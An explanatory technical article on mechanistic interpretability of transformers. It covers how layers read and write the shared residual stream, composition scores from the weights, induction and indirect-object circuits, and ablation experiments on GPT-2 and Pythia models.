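# How transformer layers communicate through one shared vector space, and when a computation can span several layers

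## The vector that all layers share, and what reading and writing it mean

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. It uses the resulting vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. At each position, every layer takes its input from the same vector and adds its output back to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Its length, d_model, is the same in every layer. d_model is 768 in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, and tens of thousands in the largest models.

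Layers can pass results to one another only through the shared vector. For example, a model can work out which currency is used in the country where Machu Picchu lies if an early layer looks up Peru and a later layer looks up Peru's currency. This works only if the later layer responds to the directions in which the earlier one wrote "Peru". The shared vector makes this possible for any pair of layers but doesn't guarantee it.

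### The running sum

Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. The MLP part (for multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of the computations inside trained networks), write layer ℓ as two additions:

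$$x'_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(x_{\ell-1}), \qquad x_\ell = x'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(x'_\ell)$$

Here $x_0$ is the embedding, the vector that the model looks up for the token itself. Substituting each line into the next gives

$$x_\ell = x_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\text{Attn}_k(x_{k-1}) + \text{MLP}_k(x'_k)\big)$$

The input to layer 9 is the embedding plus everything that layers 1 to 8 have added. No layer overwrites the vector, so a layer can remove something from it only by adding the negative of that thing.

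The design is older than the transformer. It comes from LSTMs and highway networks, which let a signal pass through a step of computation unchanged, and then from the residual networks of computer vision. One interpretation of the sum in residual networks was iterative refinement, in which each layer slightly corrects a running estimate. The view of the sum as a means of communication became standard in interpretability with *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). Their group at the AI company Anthropic popularised the name "residual stream" over the older "embedding" and described the stream as a channel that does no processing of its own, but did not present the mathematics as new.

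### What a component reads and writes

A layer writes to the stream by adding a vector to it. It reads from the stream by taking the stream's dot product with another vector, which measures how far the stream points in that vector's direction.

A single MLP neuron is the simplest component that does both. It computes

$$a = \sigma(r \cdot x)$$

and adds $a\,w$ to the stream. The vector $r$ is its read direction, $w$ is its write direction, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in *Formulation*, describe neurons as pattern detectors: the better the stream matches $r$, the more of $w$ goes in. GPT-2 small has 3,072 of them in every layer. Training sets $r$ and $w$ separately, and they usually differ. In gated MLPs, which Llama 3 and many other newer models use, each neuron multiplies two readings together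 and therefore has two read directions.

Attention heads, the units that make up the attention part, are more complicated because they involve two positions. The query-key part of a head sets where information comes from. It projects the stream at the current position to a short vector (the query) and the stream at each position up to and including that one to another (the key), and it converts their dot products into weights that sum to one. The output-value part sets what moves. It projects the stream at the source positions to short vectors (the values), averages them with those weights, and maps the average back to d_model numbers. For current position $t$ and source positions $s$, the head adds

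$$\sum_s A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, x_s$$

where $A_{t,s}$ are the weights from the query-key part. An earlier layer can thus influence a head through its queries, its keys or its values. All three are small, often 64 or 128 numbers, so a head deals with a thin slice of the stream. The heads of one layer work in parallel, and each adds its own result.

Writes and reads are both linear maps, so their matrices can be multiplied. If an early MLP writes through the matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ and a later one reads through $W_{\text{in}}$, the product $W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}$ gives the direct effect of each early neuron on the input of each later one. Elhage and colleagues call the entries of such a product virtual weights. For two neurons, the virtual weight is the single number $r \cdot w$. Composition scores use the same idea to summarize the product for two attention heads as a single number.

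Layer normalisation slightly complicates every read. Before the read, it subtracts the mean of the stream's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset. Everything except the division is a fixed map that can be folded into the read matrix. The division rescales the whole vector by a number that depends on all its entries, so growth anywhere in the stream weakens every older signal in what the layer reads. Many current models use RMSNorm, which leaves out the subtraction.

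### One read in four dimensions

Suppose the stream has only four dimensions. A component writes a signal of strength 1 along

$$w = (1,0,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$$

and a later component reads along $r = (1,0,0,0)$. The reading is $r \cdot w = 0.71$. That is the gain of the connection, and also its virtual weight.

Now suppose a third component adds an unrelated signal of length 1, $u = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0)$. The reader picks up $r \cdot u = 0.6$ of it as interference. Its total reading is 1.31, and it cannot tell from that total how much came from the original signal (0.71) and how much from $u$ (0.6). A constant offset of −0.6 in the reader would cancel the interference if $u$ were present on every input, but no constant offset can do so if the presence of $u$ varies with the text.

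A good read direction depends on what else the stream carries. Here, a reader along $w$ has a gain of 1 but also picks up interference of 0.42. A reader along $(0,0,1,0)$ has a gain of 0.71, the same as the original reader, but picks up no interference because the third coordinate of $u$ is zero. A reader that points well away from the write direction can therefore be better than one that points exactly along it.

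A signal of strength $s$ appears in the stream as $s\,w$, and this rule is called the signal's encoding. The subspace through which this writer affects this reader is called their channel, which in this example is the first coordinate alone.

### Crowding, and the tools for seeing through it

An overlap of 0.6 is large, since two random directions in a 768-dimensional space typically overlap by about 0.036 (one over the square root of 768). But a real stream carries many signals at once. If a thousand unrelated signals of unit length point in random directions, their small overlaps with one reader typically add up to about 1.1, more than the signal in the example.

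The stream is probably crowded, because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions a hundred to one, and so do the neurons in later layers that might read their output. The usual explanation for how so much information fits is superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually modelled as a direction. Under superposition, the model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly orthogonal directions. Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis. The main evidence for it is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, which can also happen without superposition.

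Researchers have three main ways to find out which components and directions matter. First, in ablation, they remove a component or direction, or hold it at its average value, and see what stops working. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) ablated one group of connected attention heads, which removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy patterns from earlier in the text. Second, in patching, they replace an internal vector with one from another run or another layer and see what changes. Third, they train feature dictionaries. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few feature directions from a large learned set. A transcoder similarly computes a whole MLP layer's output from a few active features. Wang points out that these features also read and write through linear maps, so researchers can treat them as components too. A circuit is a set of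 components, together with the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation.

### Agreement without a fixed frame

No outside standard determines which direction in the stream two layers must use for the same concept. For example, nothing about the first coordinate makes it the place to represent "Peru".

We can see this by rotating the first two coordinates of the writer, the reader and the unrelated signal in the example by 90 degrees. The write direction becomes $(0,1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, the read direction $(0,1,0,0)$ and the unrelated signal $(-0.8, 0.6, 0, 0)$. The gain is still 0.71 and the interference still 0.6. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves the general case for transformers with RMSNorm. If we multiply the embedding and every write matrix by one orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), and every read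 matrix, including the one that produces the final predictions, by that matrix's inverse, the model's outputs stay exactly the same. Ordinary layer normalisation breaks this symmetry because subtracting the mean singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. But we can fold the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices, which gives an equivalent model with RMSNorm.

If we rotate only the reader, it points along $(0,1,0,0)$ and gets 0 from the signal and 0.8 from the interference. The stream still holds $w$ in its old place, because the skip connection (the plain addition that carries the vector past each layer) does not rotate it. Multiplying by a matrix at the boundary could repair this. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025), a compression method, does so by putting the rotation into the skip connections. A standard transformer has no such matrix there, so its layers can use any frame, but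 they must all use the same one.

Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, found signs of this freedom in trained models with 12 layers and about 125 million parameters. Two of the models differed only in their random starting point. After they were aligned by the directions they use to produce predictions, they still represented intermediate concepts in frames about 90 degrees apart, as two unrelated frames would be in so many dimensions. Oskin also inserted fixed random rotations partway up the stack before training. Twenty-five runs with thirteen different rotations reached the same quality, so the layers above and below had learned to match across the rotation between them. The models are small and the work is by one author, but the results are what the symmetry predicts.

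The finished function has this symmetry, but training preserves it only in part. If plain gradient descent starts from two rotated copies of one network, the copies stay equivalent at every step. Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, rescales each parameter separately, and *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) observes that this ties it to the coordinates. How much this matters is less clear. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), rotating the starting point changed the matrix that Adam found on a small recovery task by about a third of its size, but the quality of the recovery showed no systematic difference across twelve instances. The practical lesson for judging whether two layers communicate is to compare directions within one model, and to give no meaning to a coordinate number or to a match of raw coordinates between two models.

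### Why training tends to line layers up

Nobody tells the layers which frame to use. The pressure towards a common one follows from the sum, by the chain rule. Number all attention and MLP parts in order from 1 to $K$, let $f_k$ be what part $k$ adds to the stream, and let $g_k$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the stream just after it. Since $x_k = x_{k-1} + f_k(x_{k-1})$, working backwards gives

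$$g_i = g_K + \sum_{k=i+1}^{K} J_k^{\top} g_k$$

where $J_k$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f_k$ with respect to its input. The gradient at a write is thus one term for the final prediction plus one term for every later part. It adds up what each later reader would have the write change. (Attention heads that look back from later positions contribute terms of the same kind.)

For a neuron the term is easy to work out. A later neuron with read direction $r$ and write direction $w$ contributes

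$$\sigma'(r \cdot x)\,(w \cdot g)\; r$$

which is a multiple of $r$. Gradient descent therefore shifts the earlier write along the later neuron's read direction, towards it if more activation would lower the loss and away from it otherwise. The gradient for $r$ itself has the same factor in front, but multiplied by $x$, the stream that the neuron received. So the reader moves along the sum of what earlier layers wrote while the writers move along what later layers read.

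This pressure can fail. The terms add, so if two readers' terms point in opposite directions, they cancel. A ReLU neuron that is inactive on an example contributes nothing on that example, even if it could become useful. And a connection lowers the loss only as far as it improves predictions on the training text. If the model can answer the Machu Picchu question from a memorised association between the ruin and the currency, no term in the sum pushes the model towards a second lookup that can read the result of the first.

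### How much the linearity is worth

In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt objects to describing the stream as linear and asks, "linear with respect to what?" He grants that the stream is a sum of the layers' outputs, but those outputs are non-linear functions of what came before. If you add a vector at layer 5, the stream at layer 10 is not simply its old contents plus that vector, because layers 6 to 10 have all received different inputs and computed different outputs. He adds that a network without skip connections is also "linear" in this sense, with a weight of one on the latest layer and zero on the rest. Calling the read linear is similarly uninformative, since any function can begin with a linear step. If the read matrix has full rank, every direction in the stream can affect the layer, so the description rules nothing out.

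This account is mostly right. It implies that a virtual weight describes the direct path between two components but does not predict the total effect of a change, which also runs through everything in between. It also implies that adding a vector to steer a model, or decoding a middle layer as if it were the last, needs experimental validation.

The point about full rank applies only to whole layers, not to their parts. In one layer of GPT-2 small, the value matrices of the twelve heads each read 64 dimensions and together can cover all 768, but a single head cannot read the other 704 through its value matrix. An ordinary neuron reads exactly one direction. Wang builds on this restriction to argue that an earlier component can directly influence a later one only where the subspace the first writes overlaps the subspace the second reads, which can be checked in the weights. The comparison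 with plain feed-forward networks is also weaker than it seems, because the zeros in Hewitt's version mean that layer 9 can receive layer 2's result only if every layer in between passes it on.

Hewitt also argues that normalisation makes even a neuron's write non-linear in its activation. His formula normalises the MLP's output. In the design that Elhage and colleagues describe, normalisation comes before the read, and the write is exactly the activation times a fixed vector. Whether this part of the objection applies therefore depends on where the model normalises.

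The shared sum allows a computation to span several layers, but judging whether a particular computation does so means answering five questions. Does the later component read the directions that the earlier one wrote, with enough gain over the interference? Is the signal still there to read after the layers in between have added their output and normalisation has rescaled the total? Would the model's answer change without that reading? If a later step needs the result in a place where the model normally keeps some other input, such as the name of a country that the user typed, are the two encoded the same way? And does the first step finish early enough to leave layers for the second? If "Peru" first appears in layer 11 of 12, and layers 6 to 9 look up currencies, those layers cannot use it even if it is encoded perfectly.

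## Measuring from the weights which components are connected

The directions that components read from and write to don't change after training, so anyone who has the weights can test whether two components are connected by multiplying two matrices, without running the model. The test takes little enough compute to apply to every pair of components. It finds only possible connections, but it narrows the candidates for the slower experiments that show which connections the model uses.

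### Three ways for one head to reach another

An earlier head can reach a later one through its queries, its keys or its values, and each route has its own matrix. Let $N = W_O W_V$ be the matrix that turns what the earlier head reads into what it writes, and let $M = W_Q^\top W_K$ be the matrix with which the later head compares two positions. Write the stream as $x = \bar{x} + Nu$, where $u$ is the weighted average of the vectors that the earlier head took in and $\bar{x}$ is everything else. The later head's score for attending from position $t$ to position $s$ is then, up to a constant factor,

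$$x_t^\top M x_s = \bar{x}_t^\top M \bar{x}_s + \bar{x}_t^\top M N u_s + (N u_t)^\top M \bar{x}_s + (N u_t)^\top M N u_s$$

In the term that ends in $MNu_s$, the earlier head has changed the key at the source position. This is key composition, and its matrix is $MN$. In the term that begins with $(Nu_t)^\top$ and ends in $\bar{x}_s$, the earlier head has changed the query. This is query composition, and its matrix is $M^\top N$. In the last term, the earlier head has changed both the query and the key. Wang proves that this term's normalised size can't exceed the score for either key or query composition, so a separate score is unnecessary.

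The matrix for value composition is $N'N$, where $N'$ is the later head's output-value matrix. Value composition changes what the later head moves, while key and query composition change where that head attends. Two heads joined by value composition act like one head that carries information over two hops.

Before multiplying, we fold the fixed part of layer normalisation into the read matrices. The remaining division scales everything a reader receives at one position by the same factor, so it doesn't change which writers rank highest for that reader. But the strength of a path through several layers varies with the input at every step.

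### A score and its chance level

In GPT-2 small each of these products has 768 × 768 entries, so it helps to have a single number. Elhage and colleagues proposed the composition score for pairs of heads. Wang extends it to any read matrix $R$ and write matrix $W$ and calls it the coupling coefficient:

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For heads, $W$ is $N$, and $R$ is $M$ for keys, $M^\top$ for queries and $N'$ for values. Using $M$ rather than $W_K$ alone excludes key directions that no query can match. For two neurons, $C$ is the absolute cosine between the write direction and the read direction, so the writer and reader in the four-dimensional example above have $C = 0.71$.

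$C$ is easier to interpret after we split each matrix into its perpendicular directions, each with its own strength (its singular vectors and singular values). Let $p_k$ be the share of the reader's squared strength on its direction $k$, $q_\ell$ the writer's share on its direction $\ell$, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ the angle between the two. Then

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

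So $C^2$ is an average of squared cosines in which strong directions count for more. Suppose a writing head and a reading head use the same two directions, and each has 90% of its squared strength in one of them. If both heads are stronger in the same direction, $C^2 = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$ and $C = 0.91$. If the writer's stronger direction is the reader's weaker one, $C^2 = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18$ and $C = 0.42$.

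If we rotate one side at random, the expected value of $C^2$ is exactly $1/d$, where $d$ is d_model. The squared cosines between a random direction and the $d$ axes sum to one, so each averages $1/d$, and a weighted average of them does too. At $d = 768$, chance is a $C$ of about 0.036. At $d = 4$ it is 0.5, so the 0.71 in the example is unremarkable. $C$ measures how selectively two components are matched, not how much signal passes between them, so a reader and a writer that both use every direction equally score exactly at chance even though the whole signal gets through.

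The spread around chance also has an exact formula:

$$\text{Var}[C^2] = \frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)}\Big(\sum_k p_k^2 - \tfrac1d\Big)\Big(\sum_\ell q_\ell^2 - \tfrac1d\Big)$$

For two heads that each use 64 directions equally in a 768-dimensional stream, the standard deviation is only 2% of the mean. A $C$ of 0.0368 is already two standard deviations above the chance value of 0.0361. Real heads use their directions less evenly, which widens the spread, but a highly significant score can still indicate a weak connection.

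Nobody has to build the large products to get these numbers. For key composition,

$$\|MN\|_F^2 = \text{tr}(X^\top G_Q X G_V), \qquad X = W_K W_O$$

where $G_Q = W_Q W_Q^\top$ comes from the later head, $G_V = W_V W_V^\top$ comes from the earlier one, and every matrix in the trace is only 64 × 64. With this shortcut, Wang scored every pair of components in GPT-2 small in 15 seconds on a consumer graphics card, and every pair in a model with 6.9 billion parameters in 11 minutes.

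### The induction circuit

The best-understood connection between layers is the one that lets a model continue repeated text. If a document contains "Ana Ruiz" and later reaches "Ana" again, the model should look up what followed the first "Ana". A head that searches for "Ana" finds the first "Ana", which is one position too early. To find "Ruiz" instead, the head needs information stored at the position of "Ruiz" that the previous token was "Ana".

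A previous-token head in an early layer copies information about the preceding token into each position. An induction head in a later layer reads this information through its keys. Its query at the second "Ana" matches the key at "Ruiz", which records that the preceding token was "Ana", and its values carry "Ruiz" forward as the prediction. Copying this way requires both heads, which are connected through key composition.

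*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) splits the circuit into five steps. The early head attends to the previous token and copies it into the current position's stream. The later head then has to take its queries, keys and values from the right subspaces, match the query to the same token in the keys, and copy the value to the output. A high key-composition score is evidence only that the later head takes its keys from the right subspace. The head could still match what it reads there to the wrong tokens, and $C$ would be just as high.

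In a standard transformer, the circuit needs two layers because the heads in a layer all read the stream before any of them writes to it. Olsson and colleagues (2022) tested this with a change they called a smeared key. According to Barez and colleagues, the change built the previous-token head's contribution into the attention computation, and the circuit could then form in a single layer.

Real circuits often have more parts. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes a two-layer model with two previous-token heads, two induction heads and a head that attends to the current token.

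### How the pair forms in training

In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. During the same period, the models' use of earlier context improved sharply and the training loss showed a small bump. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that models of any size form these heads early, as long as they have at least two layers and more than one head per layer.

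A simple calculation suggests why the change is abrupt. Suppose the circuit's benefit is proportional to $ab$, where $a$ is the strength of the early head's write and $b$ is the strength of the later head's read. Gradient descent then raises $a$ at a rate proportional to $b$, and $b$ at a rate proportional to $a$. If both start at a small value $\epsilon$, they grow like $\epsilon e^{ct}$, where $t$ is training time and $c$ is a positive constant. Because each half is useless without the other, both stay small for a long time and then grow quickly.

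Experiments broadly fit this picture. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced a minimal transformer to 19 parameters, three of which grew large and together implemented an induction head. Training only these three gave similar dynamics, and the head emerged slightly sooner. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looked for the training examples that contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training rather than bunched around the transition. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in that window, so the transition doesn't need a burst of special data.

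The connection also becomes more selective during training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked a small model whose induction heads' key-composition scores with unrelated first-layer heads fell in the later stages.

The timing and the members of the circuit vary more than the early work suggested. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined ten checkpoints in each of three models with about a billion active parameters. Most of the final induction heads were already identifiable within the first 0.3–2% of training. In OLMo 1B, this meant 23 billion tokens, several times Olsson's window, though the previous checkpoint examined was at 10 billion. Of all the heads that passed the induction test at formation or at the end of training, only about a third passed at both points. Some early induction heads turned into heads that always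 attend to the first token, and ablating those no longer mattered. Others turned into heads that detect repeated tokens, and the model still depended on them for copying. A list of the heads in a circuit is therefore valid only for the checkpoint it came from.

### Every connection in seven models

Researchers first used composition scores to test a few named heads. Wang computed $C$ for all eligible pairs of components in seven models: three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M, and Pythia models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The components are heads, neurons, and the matrices that embed the input and produce the predictions. GPT-2 small has 633 million eligible pairs, nearly all between neurons.

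Depending on the model, 70–89% of head pairs lie more than two standard deviations from chance, compared with about 5% in a randomly initialised model. For key composition in GPT-2 small, 55% of pairs score above chance and 34% below it. Wang calls the low-scoring pairs avoidant, because the later head's read directions are closer to perpendicular to the earlier head's write directions than random directions would be. For value composition, 65% of pairs are avoidant and 25% score above chance. Low overlap would reduce interference, but Wang leaves open why the overlap is low.

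Most pairs of neurons are about as aligned as chance predicts, but some are much more aligned. In GPT-2 small, Wang found 2,066 pairs with an absolute cosine similarity above 0.5, where none would be expected by chance. On ordinary text, the activations of these connected neurons had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

So many head pairs score significantly above chance that a cutoff at chance would connect almost all of them. Wang therefore compared each pair with others of the same composition type and the same distance in layers, and kept those that stood out within that group, aiming for at most 5% false discoveries. In GPT-2 small this left 1,051 of 28,512 candidate edges (9,504 pairs of heads, each with three ways to connect). The number depends heavily on the statistics used. Wang estimated the normal spread from medians, and using means and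 standard deviations instead, which extreme scores distort, would remove 61% of the edges.

The edges often skip layers, so a search for connections should extend beyond the next layer or two. The median distance between connected heads is five layers, compared with four for all eligible pairs. About 6% of head pairs in neighbouring layers have an edge, while 12–14% of pairs ten or eleven layers apart do. Each distance has its own cutoff, so the higher percentages don't mean that distant heads couple more strongly in absolute terms.

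Public checkpoints of the Pythia models show the order in which this structure appears. At the start, every type of composition is at chance. By step 1,000 of Pythia-160m, 61% of pairs are above chance for keys and 73% for queries, and almost none are below. Avoidance for keys and queries appears between steps 1,000 and 4,000, and for keys it covers 27% of pairs by the end of training. For values, avoidance grows from 7% of pairs at step 1,000 to 63% by the end. Pythia-2.8B follows the same order. Step 1,000 is about 2 billion tokens. If induction heads form in these models during the same window Olsson found, broad coupling would come before them and most of the avoidance after, but the checkpoints are too far apart to settle this.

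### Removing a community of heads

To check that the edges mean something, Wang used a standard algorithm to group GPT-2 small's heads into communities with many edges among their members. It found five communities, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers. One community of 30 heads contained all five heads that behave most like induction heads and two of the three name-mover heads. Name-mover heads supply the missing name in a sentence like "Tom and Sara were at the park, and Tom threw the ball to" (here, Sara).

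Each test prompt was 128 random tokens followed by a copy of them. The model can't predict random tokens the first time but can copy them the second time, so the drop in loss from the first block to the second measures copying. The ablation mentioned earlier, which held the outputs of the 30 heads at their averages, removed 94.7% of this drop. Ablating random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed 1.9%, and ablating the five induction heads alone removed 60.8%.

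The random sets are a weak comparison because Wang chose this community for its induction heads. Ablating only the 25 other members is a better test. It removed 72.9% of copying, compared with 2.8% for their own matched controls. The weights therefore revealed heads that copying depends on but that a search for induction behaviour had missed.

Single edges are less reliable, because a top-ranked connection can be real without being necessary. L4H11 (head 11 of layer 4, counting from zero) writes most strongly to the keys of all five induction heads, and it is a previous-token head, as expected from the circuit. Ablating it alone removed only 1.9% of copying, probably because other heads supply the same information.

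Wang repeated the experiment on five more models:

| Model | Heads in the community | Copying removed: five induction heads | Whole community | Random heads, same layers | Random heads from outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
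| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |

(The controls for GPT-2 small are a second random draw, and values above 100% mean that the second block became harder to predict than the first.) The result is convincing for the two smaller GPT-2 models. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 43% of all heads, so membership does little to identify which heads do the copying, and half of the 443 layer-matched control heads were themselves members. Almost any ablation breaks GPT-Neo-125M, so its result is not evidence either way.

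### Two directions that copying depends on

Wang also pooled the matrices of all heads with the embedding and output matrices to find the stream directions they use most. Each matrix $X$, arranged so that its columns are directions in the stream, contributes $XX^\top/\|X\|_F^2$ to a sum, and the leading eigenvectors of the sum are the most widely used directions. Wang kept the two of the top ten that carry the most positional information relative to token information, because copying requires tracking the order of tokens. GPT-2 has a matrix of position embeddings to compare the directions with. The Pythia models have none, so Wang estimated one from activations, which means that the choice of directions for those models doesn't come from the weights alone.

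Projecting these two directions out of the stream before every layer and before the final prediction removed 82–96% of copying in six models. Random pairs of directions removed at most 3%. But the model's loss on ordinary text rose too, by 1.3 to 9.7 nats (one nat means that the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.7). The table compares these directions with the top two principal components of the activations, a standard way to find important directions:

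| Model | Copying removed, pooled weights | Rise in text loss | Copying removed, activation PCA | Rise in text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 | 87.4% | 7.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 | 88.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 | 86.6% | 3.4 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | 8.1 | 42.0% | 3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 | 78.0% | 7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 | 84.5% | 8.2 |

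In the Pythia models, the deletion destroys far more than copying. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so a model whose loss starts at 2 or 3 nats and rises by 8 to 10 predicts about as badly as uniform guessing, or worse. It would be surprising if such a model could still copy. In Pythia-2.8B, deleting the two main directions of the positional matrix instead removed slightly more copying (87.9%) and raised the loss less (6.5 nats).

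The claim is better supported in GPT-2 small and large, where activation PCA removes about as much copying but harms prediction of ordinary text much more. Even so, a loss increase of 1.6 nats cuts the typical probability of the correct token to a fifth, and ablating the 30-head community removed slightly more copying while raising loss by only 0.51 nats. The most likely explanation is that the two directions carry positional information that many circuits need, including the one for copying.

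### A ranking that ignores strength

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, argue that $C$ gives too much weight to a few strong directions. Their alternative compares only the subspaces. If $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit directions spanning what one head writes and what another reads, the projection kernel is

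$$\text{PK} = \|U^\top U'\|_F^2 = \sum_i \cos^2\theta_i$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the best-matched pairs of directions. It runs from 0 to 64 for heads with 64 dimensions, and random subspaces in GPT-2 small average 5.3. In the earlier example of two heads that share two directions, PK is 2 in both cases, while $C$ is 0.91 or 0.42 depending on whether their strengths match.

Across all head pairs in GPT-2 small, the two measures rank pairs similarly, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. But among pairs in the top 3% of either measure, the strongest connections and the ones a researcher would follow up first, the correlation falls to between −0.25 and 0.19.

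Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the two rankings by checking how well the top pairs in each pick out the 36 of 144 heads with labelled roles, most of them from the name-copying task. The projection kernel had an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.395, against 0.265 for the composition score. A random ranking would score about 0.25, since a quarter of the heads are labelled. The projection kernel also beat the composition score on average in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. But for value connections in GPT-2 small, two general measures of matrix similarity did better than either.

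This benchmark measures how well a method finds heads that researchers had already labelled for a few functions, so it counts a real connection that serves another function as a mistake. Wang's community ablation tests function more directly, and the composition score did well on it. The reasonable course is to compute both measures and trust a connection more if it ranks highly in both. The weights need the same preparation each time, because folding in layer normalisation substantially changes composition scores.

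Many newer models also have several heads share one set of key and value matrices. This produces ties in parts of the analysis, and Yamagiwa and colleagues warn that their method may not transfer directly to these models.

### Permitted connections and actual use

A high score means that one component's output can reach another, but this may rarely happen on the texts we care about, because the earlier neuron hardly ever fires or the later head attends elsewhere. The score also drops the sign, so it doesn't show whether one neuron excites or suppresses another. It covers only the direct path, while an MLP in between may pass the same information on in different directions.

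Low scores can also mislead. In the name-copying circuit, heads that detect the repeated name influence a later group of heads through their keys, but none of these connections are among the 30 key connections that the projection kernel scores highest.

Running the model on relevant text helps but isn't enough to show which components a task uses. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) ranked upstream heads in GPT-2 small on 100 name-copying prompts. Two layer-0 heads that detect repeated tokens ranked at or near the top almost every time. But they ranked just as highly on comparison prompts in which no name repeats, because they write at every position, so their high rank was not evidence that name copying uses them.

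A single score can also miss a narrow connection. Suppose two heads each spread their strength evenly over 64 directions and share exactly one. That direction adds $1/64^2$, or 0.00024, to $C^2$, whose value by chance is 0.0013, so $C$ rises only from 0.036 to about 0.039. The shared direction may still carry everything the later head uses, and finding it requires examining the individual directions in the product $RW$ rather than its overall size.

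## Isolating the direction that carries a signal, and testing that it is used

To find a connection that runs through only one or two directions, we split the writing head into single directions and score each one against the reader. We then change the signal along the best-scoring direction and test whether the reader responds. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) did this in *Talking Heads*, using GPT-2 small and a task whose circuit researchers had already mapped.

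### The indirect-object circuit

The task is the name copying mentioned earlier, as in "Tom and Sara were at the park, and Tom threw the ball to" (Sara). Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out in 2022 which heads GPT-2 small uses for it. If 3.0 stands for head 0 of layer 3, the main steps are:

1. At the second "Tom", the duplicate-token head 3.0 attends to the first "Tom" and writes a signal that this token is a repeat.
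2. At the final "to", the inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 read this signal through their values and write a signal of their own.
3. The mover head 9.9 reads the second signal through its queries. It then attends less to "Tom" and more to "Sara", and copies "Sara" to the output.

Head 3.0 connects to head 7.9 through value composition, and 7.9 connects to 9.9 through query composition. Merullo and colleagues measure the result with an inhibition score, which is 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first occurrence of the repeated name. The score averages about 0.7 in the unaltered model.

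### Splitting a head into rank-one parts

A head's output-value matrix $N$ has rank 64 in GPT-2 small. Singular value decomposition rewrites it as a sum of 64 simple matrices:

$$N = \sum_{k=0}^{63} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

The $u_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the $v_k$. Each part behaves like a neuron without the non-linearity. It reads along $v_k$ and writes along $u_k$ with strength $\sigma_k$, which is largest for part 0.

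We can now score each part against a reader. If $R$ is the reader's matrix ($M^\top$ for queries, $N'$ for values, as before), the composition score of part $k$ simplifies to

$$C_k = \frac{\|R\,u_k\|}{\|R\|_F}$$

The strength $\sigma_k$ cancels, so a weak part can score as highly as a strong one. The squared score of the whole head is an average of the squared $C_k$, weighted by the share $q_k$ of the writer's squared strength on each direction:

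$$C^2 = \sum_k q_k C_k^2$$

This averaging hides narrow connections in the overall score. When two heads share one of their 64 directions, as in the earlier example, the overall score barely rises, but the shared direction alone scores 0.125, more than three times chance.

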